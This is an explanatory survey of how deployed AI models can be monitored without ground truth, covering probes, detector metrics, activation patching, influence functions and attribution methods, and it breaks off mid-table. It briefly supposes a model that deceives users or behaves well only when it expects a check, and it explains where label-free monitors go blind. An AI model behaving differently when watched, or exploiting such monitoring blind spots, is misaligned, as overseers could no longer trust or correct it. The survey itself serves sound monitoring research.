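# Monitoring Deployed AI Models Without Ground Truth: Which Interpretability Tools Still Work

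## What a monitor can see after deployment, and where tools need the right answer

An AI model is deployed once people use it for real work, such as scoring loan applications, reading hospital scans or answering the public's questions through a chatbot. Monitoring means collecting and analysing data from the running system to check whether it still behaves as its operators expect. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, has produced many tools that could help, since they examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. But researchers developed many of these tools on test sets where they already knew the correct answers or had planted the behaviour they were looking for, and operators usually lack that knowledge after deployment.

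Ground truth is the correct answer for an input (this applicant will default, this scan shows a tumour), or the true fact about the model's behaviour that a tool should detect (the model is deceiving its user, say). *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the ideal monitor in terms of a model f and an oracle Ω that returns the right answer. The monitor raises an alarm on input x exactly when f(x) ≠ Ω(x). Nobody has Ω in deployment, so every real monitor must use a substitute.

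### What an operator can record

For each request to a language model, the company running it can record the input, the output, the output probabilities and the activations. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Model confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own output. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes the input.

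Getting activations out of live traffic is an engineering problem because a serving engine processes many users' requests in one batch, and the rows of numbers belonging to each user move from step to step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that tracks those rows. The operator specifies a layer and a token position, and the library returns the matching activations for each request while the model is still writing. A check on these activations can stop a request before any harmful text appears. A text filter has to wait for the text, but it also works on models that a company rents and whose activations it can't access.

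None of these records contains the right answer or the model's purpose, if it has one. A reliably honest model and one that behaves well only when it expects a check could give the same correct, polite reply. Their activations might differ, but to use that difference, someone has to establish which activation patterns go with which purpose, and that also requires ground truth.

### Why the labels are missing

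A label is the ground truth attached to an example. Labels are unusually easy to get in some systems. In internet advertising, for example, they arrive automatically and almost immediately (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020, *Monitoring and explainability of models in production*).

Often the outcome hasn't happened yet. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period. It lasts 30 to 180 days for payment fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. Some outcomes are never observed because acting on the model's output prevents them. For example, a bank that blocks a payment will not find out whether it was legitimate.

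In other settings, the right answer exists but is too expensive to obtain. Klaise and colleagues note that labelling even a small sample of medical images takes time and expertise, and that the experts then disagree. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, separates this economic problem from a harder one, where the model does work that its supervisors cannot follow. More money for checking does not help there. It also does not help when the question is what a model intends, because no expert can look that up.

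Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Fifteen reported missing ground truth as an obstacle, but only eight offered partial solutions, mostly substitute measurements whose reliability remains an open question.

### Probes, and how to score a detector

Companies have taken probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, further into live use than any other interpretability tool. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, and turns the sum z into a score between 0 and 1 with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

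If an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe's weights were (1, 0.5, −2), the weighted sum would be 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the score would be σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. With a threshold of 0.6, this request would raise an alarm. Real activations contain thousands of numbers for every token, and a basic linear probe averages its sums over all tokens in the prompt.

Suppose such a detector checks 1,000 requests, 20 of which are bad. If it raises an alarm on 16 of the 20, its recall (the share of bad cases that raise an alarm) is 80%. If it raises an alarm on 49 of the 980 good requests, its false positive rate (the share of good cases that raise an alarm) is 5%. Moving the threshold to increase recall increases the false positive rate too. The share of alarms that are real also depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that are bad, which is 2% here.

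AUROC measures a detector's performance without depending on a particular threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An operator with a high AUROC still has to decide where to set the threshold. Computing any of these measures requires knowing which cases were bad.

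They also describe one set of data, and live data may differ. A difference between the data a tool was built on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. In one demonstration by Guérin and colleagues, an image classifier was right on 93.7% of its original test images but only 37.9% of the same images after strong brightening. Distribution shift can also make detectors less accurate. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

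In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. In label shift, the mix of right answers changes (fewer patients are ill, for example), but ill patients look the same as before. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes. According to Solozobov's table, an operator without labels can observe covariate shift in the inputs and can partly observe label shift, but can't observe concept drift unless the inputs happen to change with it.

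### Four points at which a tool can need ground truth

"This tool needs labels" can mean four different things, and a tool may need labels at more than one point.

- A per-input label is ground truth for the very input under analysis, at the moment of analysis. An analyst who wants to find which parts of a network raised the probability of the correct answer "Paris" has to know that the answer is Paris.
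- Fitting labels are ground truth for a past set of examples, which developers use to train a detector. A probe for harmful requests learns its weights from prompts that people have already sorted into harmful and harmless. After that it runs without labels.
- Threshold labels decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. Whether 0.6 or 0.8 is the right cut-off depends on how many good and bad cases fall on either side, and someone has to know which are which.
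- Validation labels measure how often a detector is right. A team that reports 80% recall must have had a list of the bad cases to count against.

The Gemini probes need labels for training, setting a threshold and testing. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on one labelled collection of prompts and set the threshold on a second, choosing the value that minimised a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms for ordinary traffic. They tested the probes on a third collection, which they made deliberately different from the first two. After deployment, a probe needs only the activations from each new prompt. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) similarly trains its detector on labelled chunks of long agent transcripts, then runs it inside the serving engine. Khatri's library contains no trained probes. Users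 supply their own, so the labels used for fitting are needed only before the first live request.

A trusted set is a weaker form of fitting labels. It contains only examples on which the model is known, or assumed, to behave normally. How much the lack of bad examples limits a detector depends on the task, but there is one theoretical result. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that must eventually decide whether a model ever produces false statements. If the detector learns from true statements alone, the task is impossible for most collections of possible "worlds", however many examples it gets. Adding statements labelled as false makes the task possible for every countable collection. The setting is very abstract (no prompts, unlimited time, clean data), so we can infer little about any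 particular detector from this result. But in practice too, true examples alone do not show that a statement missing from them is false.

Validation labels are hardest to get for tools that explain a model's decisions. According to *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a textbook chapter, real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations, and only simulated data offer something close to it. A developer who can check whether a loan defaulted still has no comparable record of why the model predicted that it would.

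### Two worlds with the same data

Could a clever enough statistic make up for the missing labels? In general it cannot, and the argument is short.

A classifier that sorts messages into two classes, 0 and 1, could receive the same 1,000 messages in two different settings. Its activations, outputs and probabilities would be the same in both. In the first setting, the classifier is right on 900 messages. In the second, every correct answer is reversed, so it is right on 100. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, give a simple example in which a model learns to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1, and people later swap the meanings of the two.

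A label-free monitor computes its score from the inputs, activations, outputs and probabilities, perhaps together with labelled examples saved from before deployment. All of these are identical in the two settings, so the score is identical too, and the monitor raises an alarm with the same probability in both. If an operator tunes it to raise an alarm at most 5% of the time when accuracy is 90%, it has at most a 5% chance of raising one when accuracy is 10%. Using a second language model to read the transcripts doesn't help, since it returns the same verdicts in both settings.

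A monitor that scores single messages does no better. The messages the classifier gets wrong in the first setting are exactly those it gets right in the second, so a score that detects errors with an AUROC of 0.8 in the first has an AUROC of 0.2 in the second.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem extends beyond complete reversals of meaning, which are rare. Even if the operator has perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs, an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data is identifiable only if some further assumption fixes the probability of each answer for each input. The proof starts with two different answer rules that both fit everything the operator has observed. It then constructs a classifier that answers 0 wherever the first rule makes 1 more likely than the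 second does, and 1 wherever the first rule makes 1 less likely. This classifier has a higher error rate under the first rule than under the second, and no unlabelled data can show which rule holds.

The paper's example contrasts covariate shift with label shift, and the difference can be shown with small numbers. In a hospital where half the patients are ill, a shadow appears on 90% of ill patients' scans and 30% of healthy patients' scans. A classifier that answers "ill" whenever there is a shadow is right on 80 of 100 patients. At a second hospital, only 36 scans in 100 show a shadow. This may be covariate shift, where scans with and without a shadow imply the same chance of illness as before. The classifier would then be right on 83 patients. It could also be label shift, where illness looks the same on scans as before but only 10 patients in 100 have it. The classifier would then be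 right on 72. Both explanations are plausible and fit the scans exactly.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) applies this argument to data from 1.37 million real loans. Four monitors tracked the input features and the model's scores, uncertainty and confidence. Reversing the recorded outcomes of up to a quarter of the loans in a year changed none of the readings. This result was guaranteed because none of the monitors uses outcomes, so the experiment is a check that no labels had leaked into the software. It is still a useful illustration of how an operator's dashboard would show no change if outcomes shifted while the inputs and the model's outputs did not.

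If two judges grade the same answer differently, at least one must be wrong, so unlabelled data can reveal some errors. Corrada-Emmanuel extends this reasoning to a set of 25 comparisons graded by two judges. The method checks every possible tally of correct answers and finds none in which both judges are more than 50% accurate on every type of answer. Any failure it flags is real, provided the questions have right answers. However, the method does not show which judge failed, and it cannot detect a failure when both judges make the same mistakes.

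A monitor needs assumptions to get further. Steinhardt and Liang assume that the input splits into three parts that are statistically independent once the true answer is fixed. They then recover the model's error rate from how often the parts agree. Their method still cannot detect the swap of 0 and 1, so it reports the most favourable reading, 90% accuracy, in both of the settings above. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) guarantees few false alarms on harmless shifts and reliable detection of harmful ones, but again only under stated assumptions. For any label-free monitor, it is useful to check what it assumes and whether that is plausible where it runs.

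Twenty randomly drawn answers with trustworthy labels are enough to tell 90% accuracy from 10% with near certainty. But *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that, with a single unreliable annotator, many combinations of annotator error and true answers produce the same data. In general, the operator then cannot work out the model's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and how often it is right.

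### The claim, read narrowly and broadly

Interpretability tools that need the correct answer for each input cannot run on a live request whose answer nobody has. They can run later, once the answer is known, for example on a loan that defaulted two years ago, but that is more an investigation of past failures than monitoring.

The broad reading, which rules out every tool that has used ground truth anywhere, including for fitting, thresholds and validation, is false as stated. The work of Kramár and colleagues fed into probes that now run in Gemini, and those probes learned from labels. A more careful version is harder to answer, because old labels describe old data. After a shift, the learned weights, the threshold and the measured error rate may all be out of date, and by the two-worlds argument the live records might not show this. So the dispute is mostly about how well old labels apply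 to new data, an empirical question whose answer will differ from tool to tool. There is little direct evidence from live systems. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 reported no formal evaluation.

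## Causal and loss-based analyses that need the correct answer for each input

On the narrow reading, the claim concerns tools that need the correct answer to the input under analysis. Influence functions, which trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples, include that answer in their formula and need it if the aim is to explain an error. Activation patching, which measures which parts of a network produced an answer, needs less, although researchers usually score it by comparing the right answer with a wrong one.

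### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one activation in a running network with a value from a different run and measures how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the altered prompt "The Colosseum is in". The analyst knows both answers, Paris and Rome, and then does the following:

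1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the altered prompt and record the output.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the value saved from the clean run. Later layers compute the rest of the answer from this mixture.

A component might be an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, or an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. The analyst repeats step 3 for every component of interest.

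The usual score relies on logits, the raw numbers a language model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, here Paris minus Rome. The score for a component is

(patched − altered) / (clean − altered),

where each word stands for the logit difference in that run. If the difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the altered run and 2 in the patched run, the score is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Restoring this one activation closed three quarters of the gap between the two runs. A score of 0 means that the swap did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour.

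An analyst who wrongly believed that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would compute Rome minus Paris instead. The three differences would be −3, 1 and −2, and the score would still be (−2 − 1) / (−3 − 1) = 0.75, because every sign flips. So the method needs two answers to compare, but the analyst doesn't need to know which is right. On a live request, an operator could compare the model's own answer with its answer to the altered prompt. The result would locate the components that produced the model's answer. Patching can therefore help explain an answer without labels, but it can't detect errors on its own, because the result would look the same whether the answer was true or false.

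Zhang and Nanda also test a score that doesn't require the two answers. It uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to calculate how much closer a patch brings the model's whole set of next-token probabilities to those of the clean run. They consider this score reasonable but generally prefer the logit difference, because it cancels out components that raise both answers equally, such as one that makes any city name more likely.

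The logit difference also has a weakness, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In the altered run, the model probably gives "Rome" a high logit. A patch that simply damages the model tends to flatten its output and lower that logit, which can look as if the patch partly restored "Paris". They recommend checking the two answers' logits separately.

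### Finding a suitable altered input

The altered input is harder to supply on live traffic than the answers are. It should differ from the original in one known respect, and the model should respond to it differently. The choice of altered input also determines which components the analyst finds. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, whereas patching from an Italian translation locates those that represent the language. Components that respond in the same way to both prompts don't show up. For example, comparing prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden can find the components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that represent that the question is about a political leader.

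These results hold only for the kind of prompts tested. For a fixed task such as naming a landmark's city, an operator could write a template that generates altered prompts automatically. A request to summarise a contract has no obvious altered version. The contract could be changed in many ways, each of which would probably identify different components as important, and the answer is several hundred tokens long rather than a city name.

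Even with a good altered input, patching can miss components that matter. If an answer requires two components to work together, restoring either one alone may have no effect, so both score 0. Patching in the opposite direction, from the altered run into the clean one, would reveal both, because breaking either one breaks the answer. But that direction can fail when two components do the same job, because the second still works when the first is broken. Heimersheim and Nanda cite earlier work in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the effect lost when researchers disabled the original.

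Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not need a second prompt. It adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject of the sentence ("The Eiffel Tower"), then restores clean activations to see which ones bring back the answer. Meng and colleagues used it to argue that language models recall facts mainly in their early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the analysis on GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and found that the peak effect of restoring those layers was two to five times larger when they added noise than when they swapped in a different landmark.

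They suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. In a task where GPT-2 small has to pick one of two names, certain attention heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With a swapped name, the heads behaved as usual, but with the two names' roles reversed. With noise, they split their attention almost evenly, 0.26 to 0.21. Heimersheim and Nanda report that researchers have not used the noise version much recently. That is a real loss, because the noise version would be the easiest to automate for live traffic.

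### Estimating the scores with gradients

Exact patching takes a separate run for every component and every pair of prompts, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects for one pair from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, a computation that gives the gradient: how fast a chosen output number changes as each activation changes. The estimate for a component is

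(altered activation − clean activation) × gradient.

If the altered prompt would raise an activation by 2, and the logit difference falls by 0.5 for each unit of increase, the estimated effect is −1. Both *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) and *AtP* (2024) average the absolute value of this estimate over many prompt pairs. When the output number is a logit difference, swapping the right and wrong answers therefore doesn't change these scores either.

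A gradient gives a straight-line estimate of the network's response, but the real response is curved. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared these estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between about 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. They correct the estimate by adding a term for the curvature, which requires one more backward pass. With Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, this reduced the error on one task from 7.4% to 0.6%. With the smaller Pythia-410M, it increased the error on another task from 22% to 47%, because the change in activation was too large for a single correction. Splitting the change into five steps reduced the error to 18%.

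A curvature term that is large relative to the estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be inaccurate. In a test on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang used this sign to flag 40% of components. This caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead patch a small sample of components exactly and use the errors they find to adjust the other estimates. On single prompts, this lowered the average error by up to 26% compared with using the same computing time to exactly measure the components with the largest estimates.

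None of these checks requires the correct answer to the prompt. The ground truth for an attribution estimate is the result of exact patching, which anyone with access to the model can compute. Operators can therefore use more compute to make the explanation more accurate, but they still won't know whether the model's answer was correct.

### Influence functions and the label inside the loss

Influence functions look for the source of a model's behaviour in its training data. They estimate how the loss on a new input would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, give the formula

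I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here z is a training example, z_test is the new input, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Both z and z_test include a label. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which gives the direction in which that example pushes the parameters.
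- H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data resists a push in that direction.
- ∇L(z_test, θ) converts the resulting change in parameters into a change in the loss on the new input.

A positive result means that giving the training example more weight would increase the loss on the new input, so the example is harmful. A negative result means it helps. Koh and Liang checked the estimates for a simple handwritten-digit classifier by removing training examples one at a time and retraining, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones.

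The loss L(z_test, θ) depends on the new input's label, so nobody can compute this quantity for a live request whose correct answer is unknown. Koh and Liang also write out the formula for logistic regression with two classes, coded +1 and −1. The new input's label appears as a factor at the front of that formula, so changing the label turns every helpful training example into a harmful one and vice versa.

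### Using the model's answer instead of the label

An operator could use the model's own answer in place of the missing correct one. For example, a model that sorts loan applications might give "approve" a probability of 0.9 and "reject" 0.1 when the right answer is "reject". With the standard loss for classifiers (minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability), the gradient with respect to the two logits is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for the other.

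| Label used in the loss | Calculation | Gradient on the logits |
|---|---|---|
| True label, "reject" | (0.9, 0.1) − (0, 1) | (0.9, −0.9) |
| Model's answer, "approve" | (0.9, 0.1) − (1, 0) | (−0.1, 0.1) |

A gradient descent step using the true label pushes the model strongly away from "approve", while a step using the model's own answer pushes it weakly further towards "approve". The second gradient is the first multiplied by −1/9. Replacing the true label with the model's answer therefore multiplies every influence score by −1/9 too, so the training examples that did most to cause the mistake appear to be the most helpful ones.

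If the model was right, the substitution changes nothing. If it was wrong and there are two classes, the same training examples still rank highest when the analyst ignores the sign, so they can see which past loans shaped the decision. With three or more classes, the two gradients generally don't lie on one line, so the ranking can change even when the sign is ignored. The operator can't tell whether the model was right without the label.

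The substituted version measures the source of the model's confidence. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the training example should make the model less confident in its prediction. The problem doesn't arise for models that learn to reconstruct their own input, because their loss contains no label. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (2022) applies influence functions to such models directly. Some anomaly detectors also avoid the label by measuring influence against a trusted set.

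Grens, Simões and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions*, go further and try to predict errors. They work on the European Space Agency's Ariel mission, which will study the atmospheres of about 1,000 planets outside the solar system. Nobody will have the true spectra (the pattern of starlight that each atmosphere lets through) to compare with a model's predictions. They therefore replace the loss on the new input with the prediction itself, which needs no label. The influence of a training example then depends on how strongly the new prediction relies on it and how badly the model fitted it. Their warning score is the sum of the squared influences, scaled by the size of the prediction, so it is high when a prediction relies heavily on badly fitted examples.

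On planets outside the training data, the ranking of predictions by this score correlated at 0.69 with their ranking by percentage error, and at 0.81 with their ranking by error in the shape of the spectrum (1 would be identical order). Computing the influences took 75 seconds, compared with an estimated 24 hours for retraining without each example in turn. This is encouraging evidence that influence can help monitor errors without a label for each new input. However, the score still requires labels for the training examples, because it depends on how wrong the model was on them. Both the training and test spectra were simulated, and if real atmospheres differ from the simulations, the model's errors on the training examples may be a poor guide to its errors on real planets. The network was also unusually simple. Only its last layer was trained, so Grens and colleagues could compute the influences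 directly instead of approximating them.

### Checking whether a known mechanism was at work

Patching can help detect errors if researchers already know how a model arrives at correct answers on some task, because they can then test whether the model used the same mechanism on a new input. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) introduces two methods based on this idea.

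Both methods start with a short description of the algorithm the model seems to use. For a question about which country a city is in, the steps are the city, the country, and the written answer. A search then finds the part of the model's activations that holds the country. It uses pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly, and looks for the part that changes the second prompt's answer to the first's when copied from the first prompt to the second.

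Counterfactual simulation applies the same kind of swap to new inputs. If someone asks which country Lyon is in and the model answers "France", the software copies the country part of the activations into, say, ten runs on other cities that the model is known to get right. If nine of these runs now produce "France", the score is 0.9. The software compares these outputs with the model's own answer, so it doesn't need the correct answer for Lyon. A low score suggests that "France" did not come from the usual mechanism, which makes the answer less trustworthy.

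Value probing takes less compute because it avoids the repeated runs. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier to read the variable's value (here, the country) from the same part of the activations, and use the probability it assigns to the most likely value as the score. The idea is that an activation that lies between the known values, or far from all of them, should get a low score.

They tested the methods mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, with five tasks:

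- picking the name that appears only once in a sentence,
- deciding whether a price lies between two limits,
- naming a city's country,
- answering multiple-choice exam questions,
- following an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of the Harry Potter books.

Each test set contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Huang and colleagues then changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the currency symbol or the wording. The table shows AUROC for some of these tests, using the best version of any method that had several.

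| Task and condition | Model confidence | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, original | 0.935 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| Names, in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| Prices, original | 0.804 | 0.907 | 0.888 |
| Prices, new currency | 0.631 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| Countries, original | 0.836 | 0.924 | 0.603 |
| Countries, new example cities in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
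| Exam questions, original | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Exam questions, distracting option added | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| Harry Potter, original | 0.682 | 0.919 | 0.774 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.860 | 0.846 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifted tests, and its performance on the name and country tasks barely fell when the prompts changed. Value probing was usually weaker. Huang and colleagues trained ordinary probes to predict correctness from the activations at the last token of the prompt, and these were much less stable. On the name task, their AUROC fell from 0.822 to 0.444 (worse than guessing) when the wording changed.

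These numbers somewhat overstate the performance of every method with several versions, because choosing the best version takes labels. On prices in a new currency, the version of counterfactual simulation that parses the final yes or no scored 0.856, while the version that compares the tokens directly scored 0.624. An operator without labels would have to guess which to use, although the parsed version is the natural choice here.

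The main limitation of counterfactual simulation is that it depends on prior knowledge of how the model solves the task. Earlier research had worked this out for the name and price tasks. For the exam questions, the researchers knew only how a model selects one of the listed options, which is the same for law as for algebra. On those questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than model confidence before the shift and only a little better after it. It also multiplies the compute needed for each request by the number of swaps. Huang and colleagues suggest using it where outputs have a fixed structure, such as medical records with references to source data, but most ordinary chatbot requests involve tasks whose mechanisms nobody has described.

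Counterfactual simulation also seems likely to miss errors that come from wrongly learned facts. If a model has learned the wrong country for a city, it could retrieve that country by the usual mechanism. The swap would then carry the country over perfectly, and the wrong answer would get a high score. The method detects answers that bypass the mechanism, and its good results suggest that such answers were common among the errors in these tests. It is less clear how common they are elsewhere.

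### Comparing a probe's reading with the answer

A model can also hold the right information and still give the wrong answer. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) uses this mismatch to detect errors. Each prompt lists eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about which action belongs to one of the nouns. The researchers draw new pairs for every prompt, so the model can't rely on facts from its training. They know every correct answer because they wrote the list.

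For each of 16 public models, they trained a linear probe to read the correct action word from the model's activations just before it answers. They split 600 labelled prompts equally between training the probe, choosing the layer, and testing. On prompts that the model got wrong, the probe was right 29% of the time for the median model and 65% for the best, compared with 12.5% for a random choice from the eight listed actions. To rule out that the probe was just picking up the most recent action word, they kept the list fixed and changed only the noun in the question. The probe's reading generally changed to match.

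The error detector compares the probe's reading with the model's answer. Its score is the probe's confidence if the two agree and minus that confidence if they disagree, so low scores indicate likely errors. For example, when the probe reads "wait" with a confidence of 0.8, the score is 0.8 if the model also answers "wait" and −0.8 if it answers anything else.

Across the 16 models, this score's AUROC was on average 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence (95% interval 0.036 to 0.126). The score needs the comparison with the output, because the probe's confidence alone gave a gain of just 0.003. Predictive entropy, a simpler baseline that measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers, did almost as well without a probe or training labels. The probe-based score beat it by only 0.025 (interval −0.025 to 0.078), so it may have no real advantage.

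Ravulapalli and colleagues also froze the probes of six models and tested them with new words, new distracting text or a different amount of interference. The average gain over model confidence was 0.100, which isn't directly comparable with 0.079 because the six models are a different selection. Their average gain before any shift was about 0.120, according to the paper's per-model results, so the advantage shrank a little. When the researchers combined two shifts, the advantage disappeared for one of the six models. They report no comparison with predictive entropy under shift, so it is still unclear whether the probe is useful enough in those conditions to justify the labels needed to train it.

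Ravulapalli and colleagues also use this disagreement to repair answers, without needing the correct answer at run time. They first compute the average activation for each action word from labelled training prompts. When the probe and the model disagree on a new prompt, they push the model's activations away from the average for the word the model gave and towards the average for the word the probe read, then let the model finish its computation. When the two agree, the researchers leave the activations unchanged.

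This raised accuracy on all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average. Pythia-1.4B went from 32% to 75%, while Qwen2.5-14B, already at 89%, gained less than one point. Pushes of the same size in a random direction fixed far fewer errors, so the probe's reading seems responsible for most of the effect.

The repair also breaks some correct answers, because the probe makes mistakes. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model most affected, 32 of every 100 answers were correct before the repair. The repair broke about 12 of these and fixed about 21 of the 68 wrong ones. The net gain was roughly nine or ten correct answers per 100, but an operator without labels would see only a large number of changed answers. On a different task or with a worse probe, the repair could break more answers than it fixes.

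It is too early to rely on either the detector or the repair in a deployed system. The answers are single words and the prompts are artificial, which is also why labelling them takes no effort. When a later instruction overwrote one of the pairs, as happens constantly in real conversations, the probe did little better than the baseline on failed prompts. In a separate replication that always intervened at the same place in the network, the repair fixed at most 19% of errors on four models outside the Pythia family. Even pushing the model towards the known correct answer fixed only 13% to 38% of errors on those models, so a better probe would not have helped much.

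## Explanations that run without labels but need someone to judge them

Feature attribution gives each part of an input (a pixel, a word, an applicant's income) a number for how much it contributed to a chosen output of the model. The operator can choose the output the model actually gave, so, unlike influence functions, feature attribution doesn't need a label or a stand-in for one. It also doesn't need the second prompt that activation patching requires. But someone then has to look at the numbers and decide whether the model should have relied on those parts of the input.

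### Three ways to compute an attribution

The simplest attribution is the input gradient. If F is the model's score for one class, the attribution of feature i is

|∂F(x)/∂xᵢ|,

which is how fast the score changes when that feature changes slightly. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, give the formulas for two popular alternatives. Integrated gradients compare the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and add up the gradients along the straight line between them:

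IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Shapley values come from game theory. They average the effect of adding feature i to every possible subset S of the other features:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [F(x with S and i) − F(x with S only)].

Here d is the number of features, and features outside the subset take some neutral value. With 20 features, each feature's sum covers 524,288 subsets, so software usually estimates it from a sample.

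A toy model with two features and the output x₁ × x₂² shows how the methods differ. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 the output is 18. With a baseline of zero, the two features get the following attributions:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 9 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 12 |
| Shapley values | 9 | 9 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide the full 18, but in different proportions. A label wouldn't show which division is better, because the methods measure different things.

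None of the three formulas contains the correct answer. If a model classifies a knee X-ray as arthritic, the operator sets F to the score for "arthritis" and gets a map of the pixels that affected that score, whether or not the patient has arthritis. Judging the map still requires ground truth about which features the model should use. If the map highlights a text tag that one hospital prints on its X-rays, only someone who knows that the tag has no medical meaning will recognize the problem.

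### Models trained to rely on an artefact

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal this kind of mistake. Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, detected arthritis from knee X-rays or identified dog breeds from photos. To create a known mistake, they added an artefact (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children before puberty, so that a model could learn to predict "pre-puberty" whenever the tag was present.

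To check that a model had learned this shortcut, they took images that it assigned to other classes, added the artefact, and counted how many switched to the linked class. A model counted as relying on the artefact if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every artefact and class. They then tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution, including input gradients and integrated gradients. They also tried SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals while computing the gradient.
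- Concept activation. The analyst collects images that show a concept, such as the tag or the wrist, and trains a linear probe to recognise it. The score measures how strongly a class responds to that direction. Each concept therefore needs its own fitting labels.
- Training-point ranking, which uses influence functions to list the training images that most affected a prediction.

When an analyst already suspects the tag, the natural test is to compute an attribution map for a tagged image and check whether it highlights the tag. The table gives the visual similarity between such maps and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high.

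| Task and method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age, input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee arthritis, input gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
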